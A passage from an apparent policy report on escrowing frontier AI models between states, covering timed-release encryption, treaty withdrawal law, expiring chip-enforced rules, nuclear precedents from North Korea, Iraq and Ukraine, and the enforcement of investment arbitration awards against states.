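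Each squaring became much faster than Rivest had expected, though nobody found a way to avoid the squarings. That is a serious problem for a treaty, which needs a date, because a puzzle fixes only a number of steps. The two solvers also differed in speed by a factor of about twenty, so a puzzle that took the better-equipped one a year would take the other about two decades. If A sets the difficulty for the best hardware B could have, B may wait far beyond the promised date, but if A sets it too low, B gets the model early.

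A also could not stop the puzzle if B broke the treaty in the second year, because B's computers could keep squaring. These weaknesses matter less if the puzzle is a fallback. The custodians would normally release the key on the agreed date, and the puzzle would open the file a few years later if they did not. A could then delay B's access to the model but not block it forever. The puzzle would still need a wide safety margin against faster hardware, and the model would become outdated while B waited.

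### Release services run by many servers

A group of servers can time the release of a key much more accurately. The League of Entropy is a network of companies, universities and foundations whose members hold shares of a signing key. At regular intervals, called rounds, enough members sign the round's number to produce a joint signature, which they publish. *tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, describes how to use these signatures to lock files until a chosen date. A depositor encrypts a file using the number of a future round, and the signature on that number later serves as the decryption key.

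The members never see the files and do not know that anyone has encrypted them, so A could not order them to withhold B's model while serving everyone else. A would have to stop the whole service, which would be much more conspicuous and would anger many other users. When Gailly and colleagues described the system, the network had 23 servers and had run without interruption since 2020.

The service still depends on its members. If enough of them collude, they can calculate every future signature and open every file early. If they shut the network down and delete their shares, files with later release dates stay locked. *Timelock Encryption*, published by drand, the project whose software the network runs, warns of both dangers and adds that the cryptography does not resist quantum computers.

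The League has already shut down a network once. In 2023 it launched fastnet, then discovered that the network's signatures did not comply with a forthcoming internet standard. As Romailler explained in *fastnet to be sunset, long live quicknet*, the fault was minor and did not threaten security, but the members voted to replace the network and delete their shares. Anyone who had locked a file until a date after the shutdown would have to encrypt it again for the new network. The operators did not know who these people were, so they could not contact them directly.

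While fastnet wound down, the plan was to cut it from 21 servers, of which 11 had to sign, to 14 servers, of which eight had to sign. The absence of seven servers, rather than 11, would then be enough to block a signature. A service that shrinks in this way becomes easier to obstruct, even if nobody intends that.

States could set up their own service with a duty to run until the last release date. If its members wanted to stop sooner, they would have to publish the future signatures, which would open everything early; delete their shares, which would lock everything permanently; or pass their shares to successors. Only passing on the shares would keep the promise to B, and enough of the old members would have to help with the transfer.

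### Delivering something obsolete

A can also obstruct B by not updating the model it deposits. Suppose A deposits its best model today and releases it on time in five years. If A's developers release a new frontier model every six months, B receives one that is ten generations old. A has kept its promise as written, though its own companies stopped depending on that model years ago.

Chips also age. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that an old generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation is launched, if installed computing power keeps growing at its recent rate. If the next generation came out a year after B installed its chips, B's cluster would stop being useful for frontier development 3.7 to 4.9 years after installation, before a five-year release. The chips would keep some value because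 they could still run finished models, but B could not use them to catch up with A.

A could also refuse to replace B's chips as they wear out. If 5% of the 10,000 chips failed each year, about 7,700 would still work after five years. Losses would be faster with sealed units, which B's technicians cannot repair. A could also leave a known security flaw in the chips unpatched, so that B would have to either run them at risk or disconnect them.

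As with other covert blocking, B would struggle to prove that any of this was deliberate. B can reduce its exposure by storing spare units and generating its own power, but it cannot stockpile future chips.

### A duty to refresh the deposit

The treaty could require A to replace the escrowed model regularly, but it would be hard to define which model A owes. A requirement to deposit "the best model in A" would include secret models that B has no way of knowing about. A more practical rule might require the deposited model to match, on agreed tests, the best model that any company in A had sold a year earlier. Inspectors could check this against products on the market. A could still evade the rule by keeping its strongest models for internal use.

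Every refresh would repeat most of the steps of the original deposit. The inspectors would have to test the new model, encrypt it and distribute new key shares, and A would have to grant another export licence. The old deposit should stay in place until the new one passes inspection, because otherwise A could replace a good model with a useless one. Each refresh would also increase A's risk, since a successful theft would give B the latest model deposited instead of one from years ago.

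If A had to refresh the deposit every year, a missed refresh would at least warn B early. B could learn in the first or second year that A had no intention of delivering, while B still had something to bargain with, whereas under a single five-year deposit it might not find out until the fifth year.

Smaller, more frequent releases would help further. Rivest and colleagues suggested that a homeowner could use timed encryption to give a lender a series of encrypted mortgage payments, one of which becomes readable each month. A could similarly release one model a year, each a year behind its best commercial product. If A defaulted, B would keep the models already delivered and lose only the later ones. But unlike the homeowner, who can hand over every payment on the first day, A can deposit only models that its developers have already trained, so B would still depend on A's cooperation for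 each new one.

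## Leaving the treaty while keeping the equipment

A state that leaves an escrow treaty can end its legal duties within months, but the locked equipment stays where it is and works as it did before. After a withdrawal by either state, State B would still have 10,000 chips and an encrypted copy of the model on its own territory, and State A would still have three key shares and a chipmaker that signs licences. The losses to the state that leaves depend partly on the treaty's wording, but more on whether its equipment needs regular permission from someone else.

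### When a state may leave

The general rules on leaving a treaty come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which is separate from the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations. According to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012), at least thirteen of the convention's articles supply exit rules when negotiators have not written their own. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.

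Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. Leaving out the clause would therefore suit B, which is waiting for a delivery. But governments rarely accept a security treaty that they cannot leave, so an escrow treaty would probably need an exit clause.

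The best-known model for a withdrawal clause is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It lets a party withdraw if, in that party's own judgement, "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA). The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are.

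Lawyers disagree about who judges the explanation. Joyner (2012) counts the NPT among the treaties that expressly let a party end its obligations unilaterally. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the right is qualified. They trace the clause to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. Britain and the United States wanted that treaty to list specific grounds for leaving, while the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred a general right. The "extraordinary events" wording was the compromise. The NPT's negotiators then added requirements to notify the Security Council and state reasons, which Bunn and Timerbaev take as a sign that the Council may assess those reasons and act on them.

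The wording still lets a state decide for itself whether to leave, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action in response. The United States and China, the most likely depositors of a frontier model, are both permanent members, so neither has much to fear from having to give the Council its reasons.

The length of the notice matters more. If the release date is 1 January 2030 and the treaty requires three months' notice, A can wait until September 2029, give notice and be free before it has to deliver anything. To prevent this, the notice period would have to be at least as long as the time between deposit and release. The treaty could also bar withdrawal from the time of deposit until the release is complete.

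### Leaving because something has changed

A could also claim that events have released it from the treaty. Article 60 covers material breach, which means unlawfully repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has two parties and one commits a material breach, the other can suspend or end the treaty. If there are more parties, the others can end it only by unanimous agreement, but a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

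If B opened a single sealed device to look for the weights, A would probably have lawful grounds to suspend delivery. A therefore has a reason to look for breaches, and might treat a seal damaged by a careless technician as evidence of an attack. Article 60 lets the treaty set its own consequences for a breach, so the parties could require a neutral panel to confirm one before A may withhold anything.

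Article 61 covers the permanent destruction of something the treaty cannot work without. A fire that destroyed every copy of the encrypted file might release A from its promise, but A cannot rely on the loss if its own breach caused it. B would have to prove that the loss was no accident.

A would be most tempted to argue that the model had turned out to be far more powerful than anyone expected. Under Article 62, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. States would set up an escrow because AI changes quickly, so A would struggle to show that nobody foresaw a large advance.

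The procedure delays states that act honestly, and it does little to protect B from a dishonest one. Except in cases of special urgency, a state that invokes one of these grounds must wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one within twelve months, either can start conciliation. A could withhold its key shares throughout, and by the end the model would be more than a year older.

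### What ends and what survives

Under Article 70, a state that leaves no longer has to perform the treaty, but its exit does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before then. A could argue that its duty to release the model still lay in the future and so ended when it left. B could reply that A had already performed its main duty by depositing the model, and that B has had a right to the key since that deposit.

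Article 70 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise, so the parties can avoid this argument by requiring neutral State C and the international body to contribute their shares on the release date even if A has left. Under the 4-of-7 scheme, those two and B could then lawfully open the file without A. Article 55 also helps. Under it, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because withdrawals leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force.

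None of this affects the lock. When A gives notice, the file in B stays encrypted and the clocks in B's chips keep counting down. A may leave lawfully while B, C and the international body can still open the file, or it may leave unlawfully and still stop B's chips.

### Chip rules that expire

Designers of AI chips can make leaving a treaty much less useful by giving the rules on each chip an expiry date. Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement for FlexHEG, the proposed secure processor and enclosure. The factory stores the public keys of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, in each device during assembly. The device accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them. The rules arrive in regular updates, and the chip locks if the owner lets them expire, for example after three months. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the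 old ones.

Suppose countries A, B and C are the three approvers, the same rules apply to the chips in all three, and A decides to leave the treaty.

| Date | What the states do | A's legal position | The chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | All three sign rules that last until 1 April | Full duties | Follow the rules |
| 1 February | A gives three months' notice | Full duties | No change |
| 1 April | A refuses to sign new rules, so B and C extend the old ones to 1 July | Full duties | Lock unless the owner installs the extension |
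| 1 May | A's withdrawal takes effect | No further duties | Still follow the old rules, including in A |
| 1 July | B and C extend the old rules again | No further duties | Lock unless the owner installs the extension |

On 1 May, A becomes free to ignore the rules, but its chips continue to enforce them. Lifting the restrictions would require new rules signed by B and C. Without those signatures, A would have to find a flaw in the software or open the chips.

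A may still be able to keep its chips running under the old rules. In the basic design, an extension applies to a version of the rules rather than to particular chips, so a chip in A would accept the same file that B and C signed for themselves. To lock A's chips, B and C would have to issue extensions that name individual devices, as operating licences do. They could then also cut off a state that had not left the treaty.

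A would also keep its veto over rule changes. Every chip in B and C would still contain A's public key and need A's signature on any new rules, including a change to remove that key. B and C could extend the old version indefinitely, but they could not tighten it or fix a flaw without A's consent, even though A had left the treaty. Designers could let the remaining approvers delete a departed state's key once the international body confirms that the state's notice period has ended. This safeguard would then depend on the international body to distinguish a real departure from an expulsion.

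How quickly expiry restrains a state also depends on when it leaves. Under a three-month rule, if A were cut off from extensions at a random moment, its chips would have about six weeks left on average. A government that planned its exit would leave just after installing an extension and have almost the full three months. Aarne and Petrie suggest that lifetimes might start at one month, so that the approvers can repair early mistakes quickly. That would also leave a departing state less time, but the approvers would have to sign extensions twelve times a year instead of four, and a refusal at any of those times could stop everyone's chips.

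### How expiry lets states hold each other hostage

With three approvers, the number of signatures needed for an extension determines who can use the expiry date as a threat.

| Signatures needed to extend old rules | Can one state keep its own chips running alone? | Can one state lock everyone's chips alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Yes | No |
| 2 of 3 | No | No |
| 3 of 3 | No | Yes |

If one signature is enough, no state can block the others by withholding its own, but the rules become easy to evade. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a state that publicly agrees to stricter rules, then secretly extends the old ones for some of its own data centres. Those chips could not detect that newer rules exist. The other states could require each chip to report which version of the rules it is running, but the owner might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. States could also keep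 each signing key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs, so that no state can issue conflicting versions, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

Requiring two signatures stops a state from doing either thing alone, but any two states can still act together against the third. B and C could refuse to extend the rules unless A released the model early. A could make the same threat against B if C depended on A's trade or military protection.

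Requiring all three to approve an extension creates the greatest danger. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the rules on its own chips could refuse an extension, which would lock the chips in every other country while its own kept working. Leaving the treaty would then help it damage its rivals' AI industries as well as free its own from the rules.

Aarne and Petrie also consider the argument that such vetoes are desirable because they let weaker states demand a share of the benefits or a higher standard of safety. B might find this attractive, since it may have little else to threaten A with. Carrying out the threat would stop B's own chips too, so it works best if A has many more chips and its economy relies on them more heavily. But B could repeat the threat at every expiry date, so A would have good reason to build chips that do not need B's signature.

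A baseline mode would limit the damage. After the rules expired, a chip would fall back to a permanent set of restrictions instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie suggest this mode might allow any computation on a small cluster with slow connections, along with tasks the approvers had irrevocably permitted, such as running models they had judged safe. If the approvers irrevocably permitted the escrowed model on the release date, A could not later stop B from running it by refusing to renew the rules.

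The fallback baseline mode would also make leaving the treaty less damaging for a state, which could keep its existing AI services running and would lose mainly the ability to train new frontier models. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would still find a long exclusion from frontier research unacceptable. They also expect that a baseline mode would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

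Another way to stop a departing state from using expiry against the others is to have no expiry date and let owners choose whether to install new rules. Owners would accept only changes that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen but never tighten. Nobody could make an owner repair a security flaw, either.

### Rules that chips enforce and rules that states only check

States could instead leave the chips unrestricted and only require proof of how their owners use them. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one enforced through the chips, provided that checking is enough to control the risks. However, a state that left the agreement could start breaking its rules the same day.

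Their reason is that the other states could respond immediately. If A's rivals discovered that it was secretly training a forbidden model, they could drop the restrictions on their own work and use all their chips. If the chips enforced the rules and A had found a way around them, its rivals would still be restricted. They might need months to free their own chips, and A could build a lead in the meantime.

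Relying on checks has the drawback of leaving states with a large stock of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, every state could immediately use them for forbidden work, and the race might be faster and more dangerous than if chip rules had slowed everyone down. Aarne and Petrie see a stronger case for enforcement if breaking the rules for even a few hours could give one state a decisive advantage, but in 2025 they did not consider this very plausible.

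States that chose enforcement could prepare for one party bypassing the rules. All the approvers might sign a version of the rules with no restrictions and lock it under a threshold scheme, to be released if inspectors confirmed a bypass. The other states could then free their chips within days. But the signed file would become the most valuable secret in the system, because anyone who stole it could unlock every chip.

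An escrow can rely on checks for compute, because B could promise to leave some chips idle and let A confirm that they are. It can't rely on checks for unreleased weights, because B could take them with it when it left the treaty.

### Replacing the locked chips

A state can also leave gradually, by building chips without the lock. Aarne and Petrie accept that any state able to manufacture AI chips independently could do this, but expect it to take long enough for others to react. The time needed depends on how fast the state's factories can make chips. For example, a state with 100,000 locked chips would need 25 months to replace them if it could make 4,000 unrestricted chips a month, but only 25 days if it could make 4,000 a day.

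No state could do all of this within its own borders when Aarne and Petrie wrote in 2025. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that proposes halting the development of superintelligence, describes a supply chain that depends on a few companies. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors in a couple of plants, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Three Korean and American companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. China is trying to replicate each step but has made slow progress.

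In the example, A's chipmaker could design an unrestricted chip quickly but would still need foreign factories and machines to produce it. The countries that supply these could refuse to do so if they had also joined the treaty. Aarne and Petrie suggest distributing the supply chain so that no state or bloc can produce chips alone. B, which has no major chipmaker, would be much worse off than A if it left and its licences expired.

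Any state may also have chips from before the treaty. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' and governments' records, followed by recalls to add the lock to some of the older chips. They expect the census to find the vast majority of these chips, because a small number of large companies own them. The census could not rule out secret government data centres, since governments can pressure companies to falsify their records.

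### Making a departing state give up its chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the same institute, would let a state leave under much the same conditions as the NPT, but with twelve months' notice. During that year, the state would have to hand over its advanced chip-making equipment and any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to internationally approved control, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

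The departing state would have to cooperate just when it had decided that the treaty no longer served its interests. If it refused, the draft would let other states respond with sanctions, cyber operations, seizure or military strikes. Such threats might deter a small country with one data centre, but they would be far less credible against a nuclear power such as the United States or China, whose participation the draft depends on most.

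Scher and colleagues mention three stronger measures they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could require continuing approval from several states, as under FlexHEG. Or states could place important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty.

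If B's chips were in C, B could leave the treaty but could not take the chips. B would have to trust C, whose government A might pressure. With mutual switches, the risk is that in a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to use its switch, and so have a reason to act first.

### North Korea's seals

North Korea's exit from the NPT shows that a notice period does little to restrain a state that already has the equipment. In 1993 international inspectors concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to visit more sites. North Korea refused, and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011) lists its stated reasons as an American and South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' demands. North Korea pulled back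 the notice one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors.

That agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme and the fuel oil deliveries stopped. In December North Korea removed the seals and disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty only on 10 January 2003, to take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

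Bunn and Timerbaev consider North Korea's reasons for withdrawing inadequate in both 1993 and 2003, and say its one-day notice could have been challenged. By the time they wrote, however, the treaty's three-month notice period had passed since the 2003 announcement. The Security Council did not act against the withdrawal, because China and Russia insisted on negotiations and China would probably have vetoed an order. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

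Like other tamper-evident equipment, the seals could not stop anyone from reaching the fuel, but inspectors learned of the breach almost at once, nearly four years before the test. Other governments could not agree on how to respond to the warning.

Foreign suppliers had little leverage over North Korea either. The Soviet Union had provided a research reactor and trained North Korean engineers, but by the 1990s North Korea could refine its own uranium and build its own reactors and plutonium plant. The fuel oil was one of the few things outsiders could withhold, and they had stopped sending it before North Korea removed the seals. If the reactor had needed a foreign signature every three months, as a licensed chip would, North Korea would have had to defeat that control before using it.

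Governments later tried to fix the law. In 2005 the European Union proposed that a state leaving the treaty should keep the nuclear facilities it had developed for peaceful purposes under inspection, and freeze imported equipment so that suppliers could have it dismantled or returned. That year's NPT conference ended without agreement on any of these proposals. In June 2009 the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal (*Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*), which it has not done. Another resolution that September urged suppliers to make continued inspection a condition of sale and supported their right to demand material back from a state that left, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*.

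A chipmaker in A could put similar terms in its contract with B. But enforcing them would mean collecting 10,000 chips from a government that refused to return them, whereas a licence can be left to expire.

Iran may soon test these rules again. In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Церковный's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (2026) reported that parliament had registered withdrawal bills by 23 November and that the lawmaker Ebrahim Azizi said members were willing to pass them. Iran could justify withdrawal by citing the American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites. Those strikes are much closer to the treaty's subject matter than a military exercise is.

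### Iraq's plan to act between inspections

Iraq planned to break the NPT without leaving it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to make one nuclear weapon from the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the fuel, and international inspectors checked it about twice a year. Iraq intended to remove the uranium between visits and finish the weapon within months.

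Inspectors found the fuel in place in November 1990 because Iraq had not yet diverted it. The bombing campaign that began in January 1991 stopped the work. Outsiders learned of the plan in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

Inspection could have failed here even if every seal had worked. If a state needs five months to turn the material into a weapon and inspectors come every six months, it can start after one visit and finish before the next. The suppliers could not recall fuel they had already delivered. But the UN embargo that followed the invasion made it very hard for Iraq to import more, and its own enrichment plants were not ready, so it could plan for only one weapon in the short term.

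Inspectors of an AI escrow would likewise need to compare how often they visit with how long an attack would take. Monthly visits could be enough for a large cluster that B would need most of a year to unlock, but not for weights that B could extract in days.

### Ukraine's missiles without the codes

Ukraine is the closest historical parallel to a state with locked equipment on its territory. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces gradually took over the bases and the care of the weapons, but Moscow kept the launch codes and the command system.

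Accounts of the period often cite an untested estimate that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain independent control of the weapons. Ukraine had relevant skills because its factories had built some of the missiles and their control systems. But it had no plant for making or servicing warheads, and would have had to build one to keep the arsenal usable for long.

The codes therefore gave other governments time to negotiate, and Ukraine's dependence on Russia reduced what it could gain by holding out. Ukraine also needed Western money, fuel for its nuclear power stations, and good relations with the governments that wanted the warheads gone. Under a January 1994 agreement with Russia and the United States, it received American help with dismantling, and reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, the United States and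 Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

Russia delivered the fuel but broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. The memorandum had no mechanism to enforce its assurances. If B were asked to surrender locked chips or its copy of a model, B would be safer accepting something it could keep in exchange, such as unrestricted chips or readable weights of an older model, than accepting another promise from A.

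### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Other states could count Ukraine's warheads as they left, and once the last one had gone, Ukraine had no arsenal. Nobody could confirm in the same way that B had given up weights it had already read, so a withdrawal clause requiring B to return them would be useful only while the file was still encrypted.

A warning also gives other states less time to respond with AI than with nuclear weapons. North Korea took nearly four years between breaking the seals and testing a nuclear device, because it had to separate plutonium and build a device that worked. A state that already had enough chips could run a stolen model within hours of decrypting it.

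Delay can also hurt a state that leaves with locked AI equipment. North Korea could wait because plutonium remains usable for decades. Chips and models age much faster, so an 18-month delay like the one in the Ukrainian estimate could erase most of the advantage B hoped to gain by leaving.

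## Investment arbitration and the limits of enforcing awards against states

Investment treaties are meant to bind a government before its interests change. Each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. It also agrees in advance that investors can bring claims before an international tribunal. More than 2,000 of these treaties are in force, and tribunals have ruled against states hundreds of times. A state can do little to stop a case from proceeding, but if it loses, it can delay payment for many years.

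### Consent that a state cannot take back

An international tribunal can normally hear a case against a state only if that state consents. In an investment treaty, the state consents in advance by making a standing offer to arbitrate, which an investor accepts by filing a claim. Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that operates under the 1965 ICSID Convention. Under Article 25 of the convention, neither side can withdraw its consent on its own once both have given it.

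The state gains little by refusing to take part. If the two sides have not formed a tribunal within 90 days, the investor can ask the chair of ICSID's governing council to appoint the missing arbitrators. If the state's lawyers stay away from the hearings, the tribunal can decide the case without them.

Most investment treaties also have a sunset clause, which protects existing investments after a state leaves the treaty, often for 10 to 20 years. A company that built a power station while the treaty applied can therefore sue the government years after it left the treaty.

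### Why winning is easier than collecting

Article 53 of the ICSID Convention makes an award final and binding. The losing side cannot appeal to any national court, but it can ask ICSID to appoint a committee that may annul the award on a few narrow grounds, such as the tribunal manifestly exceeding its powers.

Article 54 of the ICSID Convention requires every member state to recognise an award and enforce its financial terms like a final judgment of its own courts. The winner only has to present a certified copy of the award. The drafters voted against letting courts refuse enforcement on grounds of public policy. The 1958 New York Convention, which covers most other international arbitration, allows refusal on those grounds. A background paper by ICSID (2024) reviewed 124 public court decisions and found that the overwhelming majority of courts recognised and enforced the awards.

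Recognition turns the award into a local judgment, but the winner must then find the state's property and persuade a court to seize it. Article 54 leaves this step, called execution, to the law of the country where the property is. Article 55 preserves that country's rules on immunity from execution, which protect much of a foreign state's property. The rules vary, but they generally cover embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves. Property that the state uses for business is easier to seize.

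Suppose a company from State B wins $500 million against State A and tries to enforce the award in neutral State C. A has a $60 million embassy there, $900 million in central bank deposits, and a $30 million office building that it rents out. C's courts might recognise the whole award within months but let the company seize only the office building. The company would then have collected 6% of what A owes and would have to look for more property elsewhere.

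Article 54 of the convention requires foreign courts to enforce an award only where it orders a payment of money. Tribunals rarely order anything else. In *Compliance politics in international investment disputes*, Strain, Lie and colleagues (2024) found other remedies in only 19 of 260 rulings against states. If a tribunal ordered A to hand over a model, C's courts would have to recognise the order, but the convention would not require them to enforce it.

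### Spain's unpaid renewable-energy awards

Spain attracted investors to solar and wind power with generous subsidies, then cut them between 2010 and 2014. Investors sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments, and tribunals ruled for them in nearly thirty cases. As of October 2026, Spain had not paid 27 awards worth €1.75 billion, according to El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026). *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026) put the total owed at €2.367 billion in November, including interest and legal costs.

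Spain's main defence comes from European Union law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that investors from one EU country cannot use the Energy Charter Treaty to bring arbitration against another EU country. The European Commission also considers payment of these awards to be state aid, which requires its approval. In March 2025 it decided that one award against Spain was unlawful aid and told Spain not to pay it. Spain's obligations under the ICSID Convention therefore conflict with its obligations under EU law.

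The state aid argument may be weakening. In 2013 the Micula brothers, Swedish investors, won about €178 million from Romania because it had ended tax incentives early. Two years later the Commission classified the payment as state aid and ordered Romania to recover it. On 19 November 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice, proposed annulling that classification. As Sánchez de la Cruz explains, Rantos distinguished between giving a company an advantage and repairing harm the state had caused. The judges do not have to follow his opinion.

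Courts outside the EU have been much less receptive to Spain's argument. Courts in Australia, Britain and Singapore have ruled against it. In the United States, the D.C. Circuit held in 2024 that American courts could hear the creditors' cases, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. Europa Press' *La Justicia de EE.UU. condena a España al pago de 110 millones* (2026) counted nine American judgments against Spain, worth €836.6 million, by late September. Four more followed within days and added €98.1 million, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026).

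Creditors have collected very little money from these judgments so far. In the United States, they can generally seize a foreign state's property only if it is in the country and the state uses it for commercial activity there. Economía Digital's *Guerra judicial por las renovables* (2026) reported that creditors tried to reach the Spanish football federation's money, but a US court found that the federation controlled its own budget. In Belgium, the American fund Blasket froze about €75 million that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, owed to Spain's air traffic agency. A Belgian court lifted the freeze in October 2026, according to Ponce de León's *La justicia belga da la razón a España por el impago* (2026).

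Europa Press reported that Spain had paid only one award, of €23.5 million (about €32 million with interest), to the Japanese company JGC. Eurus, a Japanese subsidiary of Toyota, was still waiting for €110 million. The ban on arbitration between EU investors and EU states does not cover either company, so it cannot fully explain why Spain has left other awards unpaid.

Before the 2026 World Cup, creditors offered to suspend enforcement if Spain posted a bond with the American courts. Spain refused, as Economía Digital's *España rechaza la tregua judicial de los acreedores de laudos renovables* (2026) reported. Spain had little to gain from the offer, because the creditors could not easily find property to seize and a bond would have given them some. An escrow has to collect its deposit before the dispute begins, while the depositor still wants something in return.

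### Yukos and the $50 billion award

Yukos was Russia's largest oil company until the government pursued it for enormous tax debts, sold off its main production business and drove it into bankruptcy. In July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had in effect expropriated the company. It ordered Russia to pay the majority shareholders about $50 billion, then the largest arbitration award in history.

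Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. The tribunal held that Russia was still bound because it had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally. In 2009 Russia announced it would not join, but the treaty protected existing investments for another twenty years.

Russia had never joined ICSID, so the tribunal used different rules, which let Dutch courts review the award. A Dutch court cancelled it in 2016 and an appeal court restored it in 2020. Russia then argued that the shareholders had obtained the award by fraud. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025, more than eleven years after the award. By then interest had raised the debt to over $65 billion.

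The shareholders had started looking for property to seize long before that. Strain and colleagues record enforcement cases in Antwerp and four in Paris, each of the Paris cases against different state-owned assets. In June 2015 creditors froze Russian assets in Belgium and France, and Russia threatened to retaliate. Belgium and France then changed their laws so that creditors need a judge's permission before they seize a foreign state's property. The Spanish air traffic case in Belgium depended on this kind of permission, which the court gave Blasket and later withdrew, according to Europa Press' *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España* (2026).

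In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit sent the shareholders' American case back to a lower court to decide whether Russia had ever agreed to arbitrate with them. By then the shareholders had won in the Netherlands and defeated Russia's immunity claim in the English Court of Appeal, but they were not publicly known to have recovered much of the debt.

### Crystallex and the shares in Citgo's parent

Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, had a contract to develop one of the world's largest undeveloped gold deposits, in Venezuela. The government cancelled the contract in 2011, and in April 2016 a tribunal awarded the company $1.2 billion plus interest. Because Canada had not yet joined the ICSID Convention, ICSID administered the case under its separate rules for countries outside the convention, and Crystallex enforced its award under the New York Convention.

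Crystallex had an unusually good target because Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, owned the American refiner Citgo through a Delaware holding company. Courts normally treat a state company's property as separate from the state's own. But in 2018 a federal judge, Leonard Stark, found that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so completely that Crystallex could pursue PDVSA's shares in the holding company. Creditors have occasionally used similar links between a state and its companies in other cases. Strain and colleagues describe farmers who won an award against Zimbabwe and successfully pursued the assets of its state agricultural bank in New York.

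Venezuela paid Crystallex about $500 million under a settlement and then stopped. The company still could not sell the shares, because American sanctions on Venezuela required any buyer to have a licence from the US Treasury. The Treasury did not signal that it would support a sale until 2023. In the meantime, other creditors joined the queue, with claims totalling about $19 billion. One was Gold Reserve, another mining company. Strain and colleagues report that Venezuela paid it more than $250 million under a settlement and then fell $930 million behind.

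In November 2025, more than nine years after the award, Stark approved a sale to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott, for about $5.9 billion. Crystallex was first in line to be paid, so it could expect to receive all of the roughly $1 billion it was still owed, while many later creditors could expect little or nothing. Venezuela appealed, and Amber still needed a Treasury licence to complete the purchase.

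Crystallex got further than Spain's creditors or the Yukos shareholders because Venezuela owned a company worth billions of dollars in the United States, where the courts were willing to sell it. The sale also depended on the US government.

### Leaving ICSID

Three Latin American governments tried to escape investment arbitration by leaving ICSID. Bolivia gave notice in 2007, Ecuador in 2009 and Venezuela in 2012. Under Article 71 of the ICSID Convention, a departure takes effect six months after the notice arrives. Article 72 preserves obligations from consent given before the notice.

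The difficult question is when a state consents. If the offer in an investment treaty counts as consent, investors could keep filing claims for as long as the treaty lasts. If consent requires an investor to accept the offer, investors who have not accepted before the state gives notice can no longer file claims.

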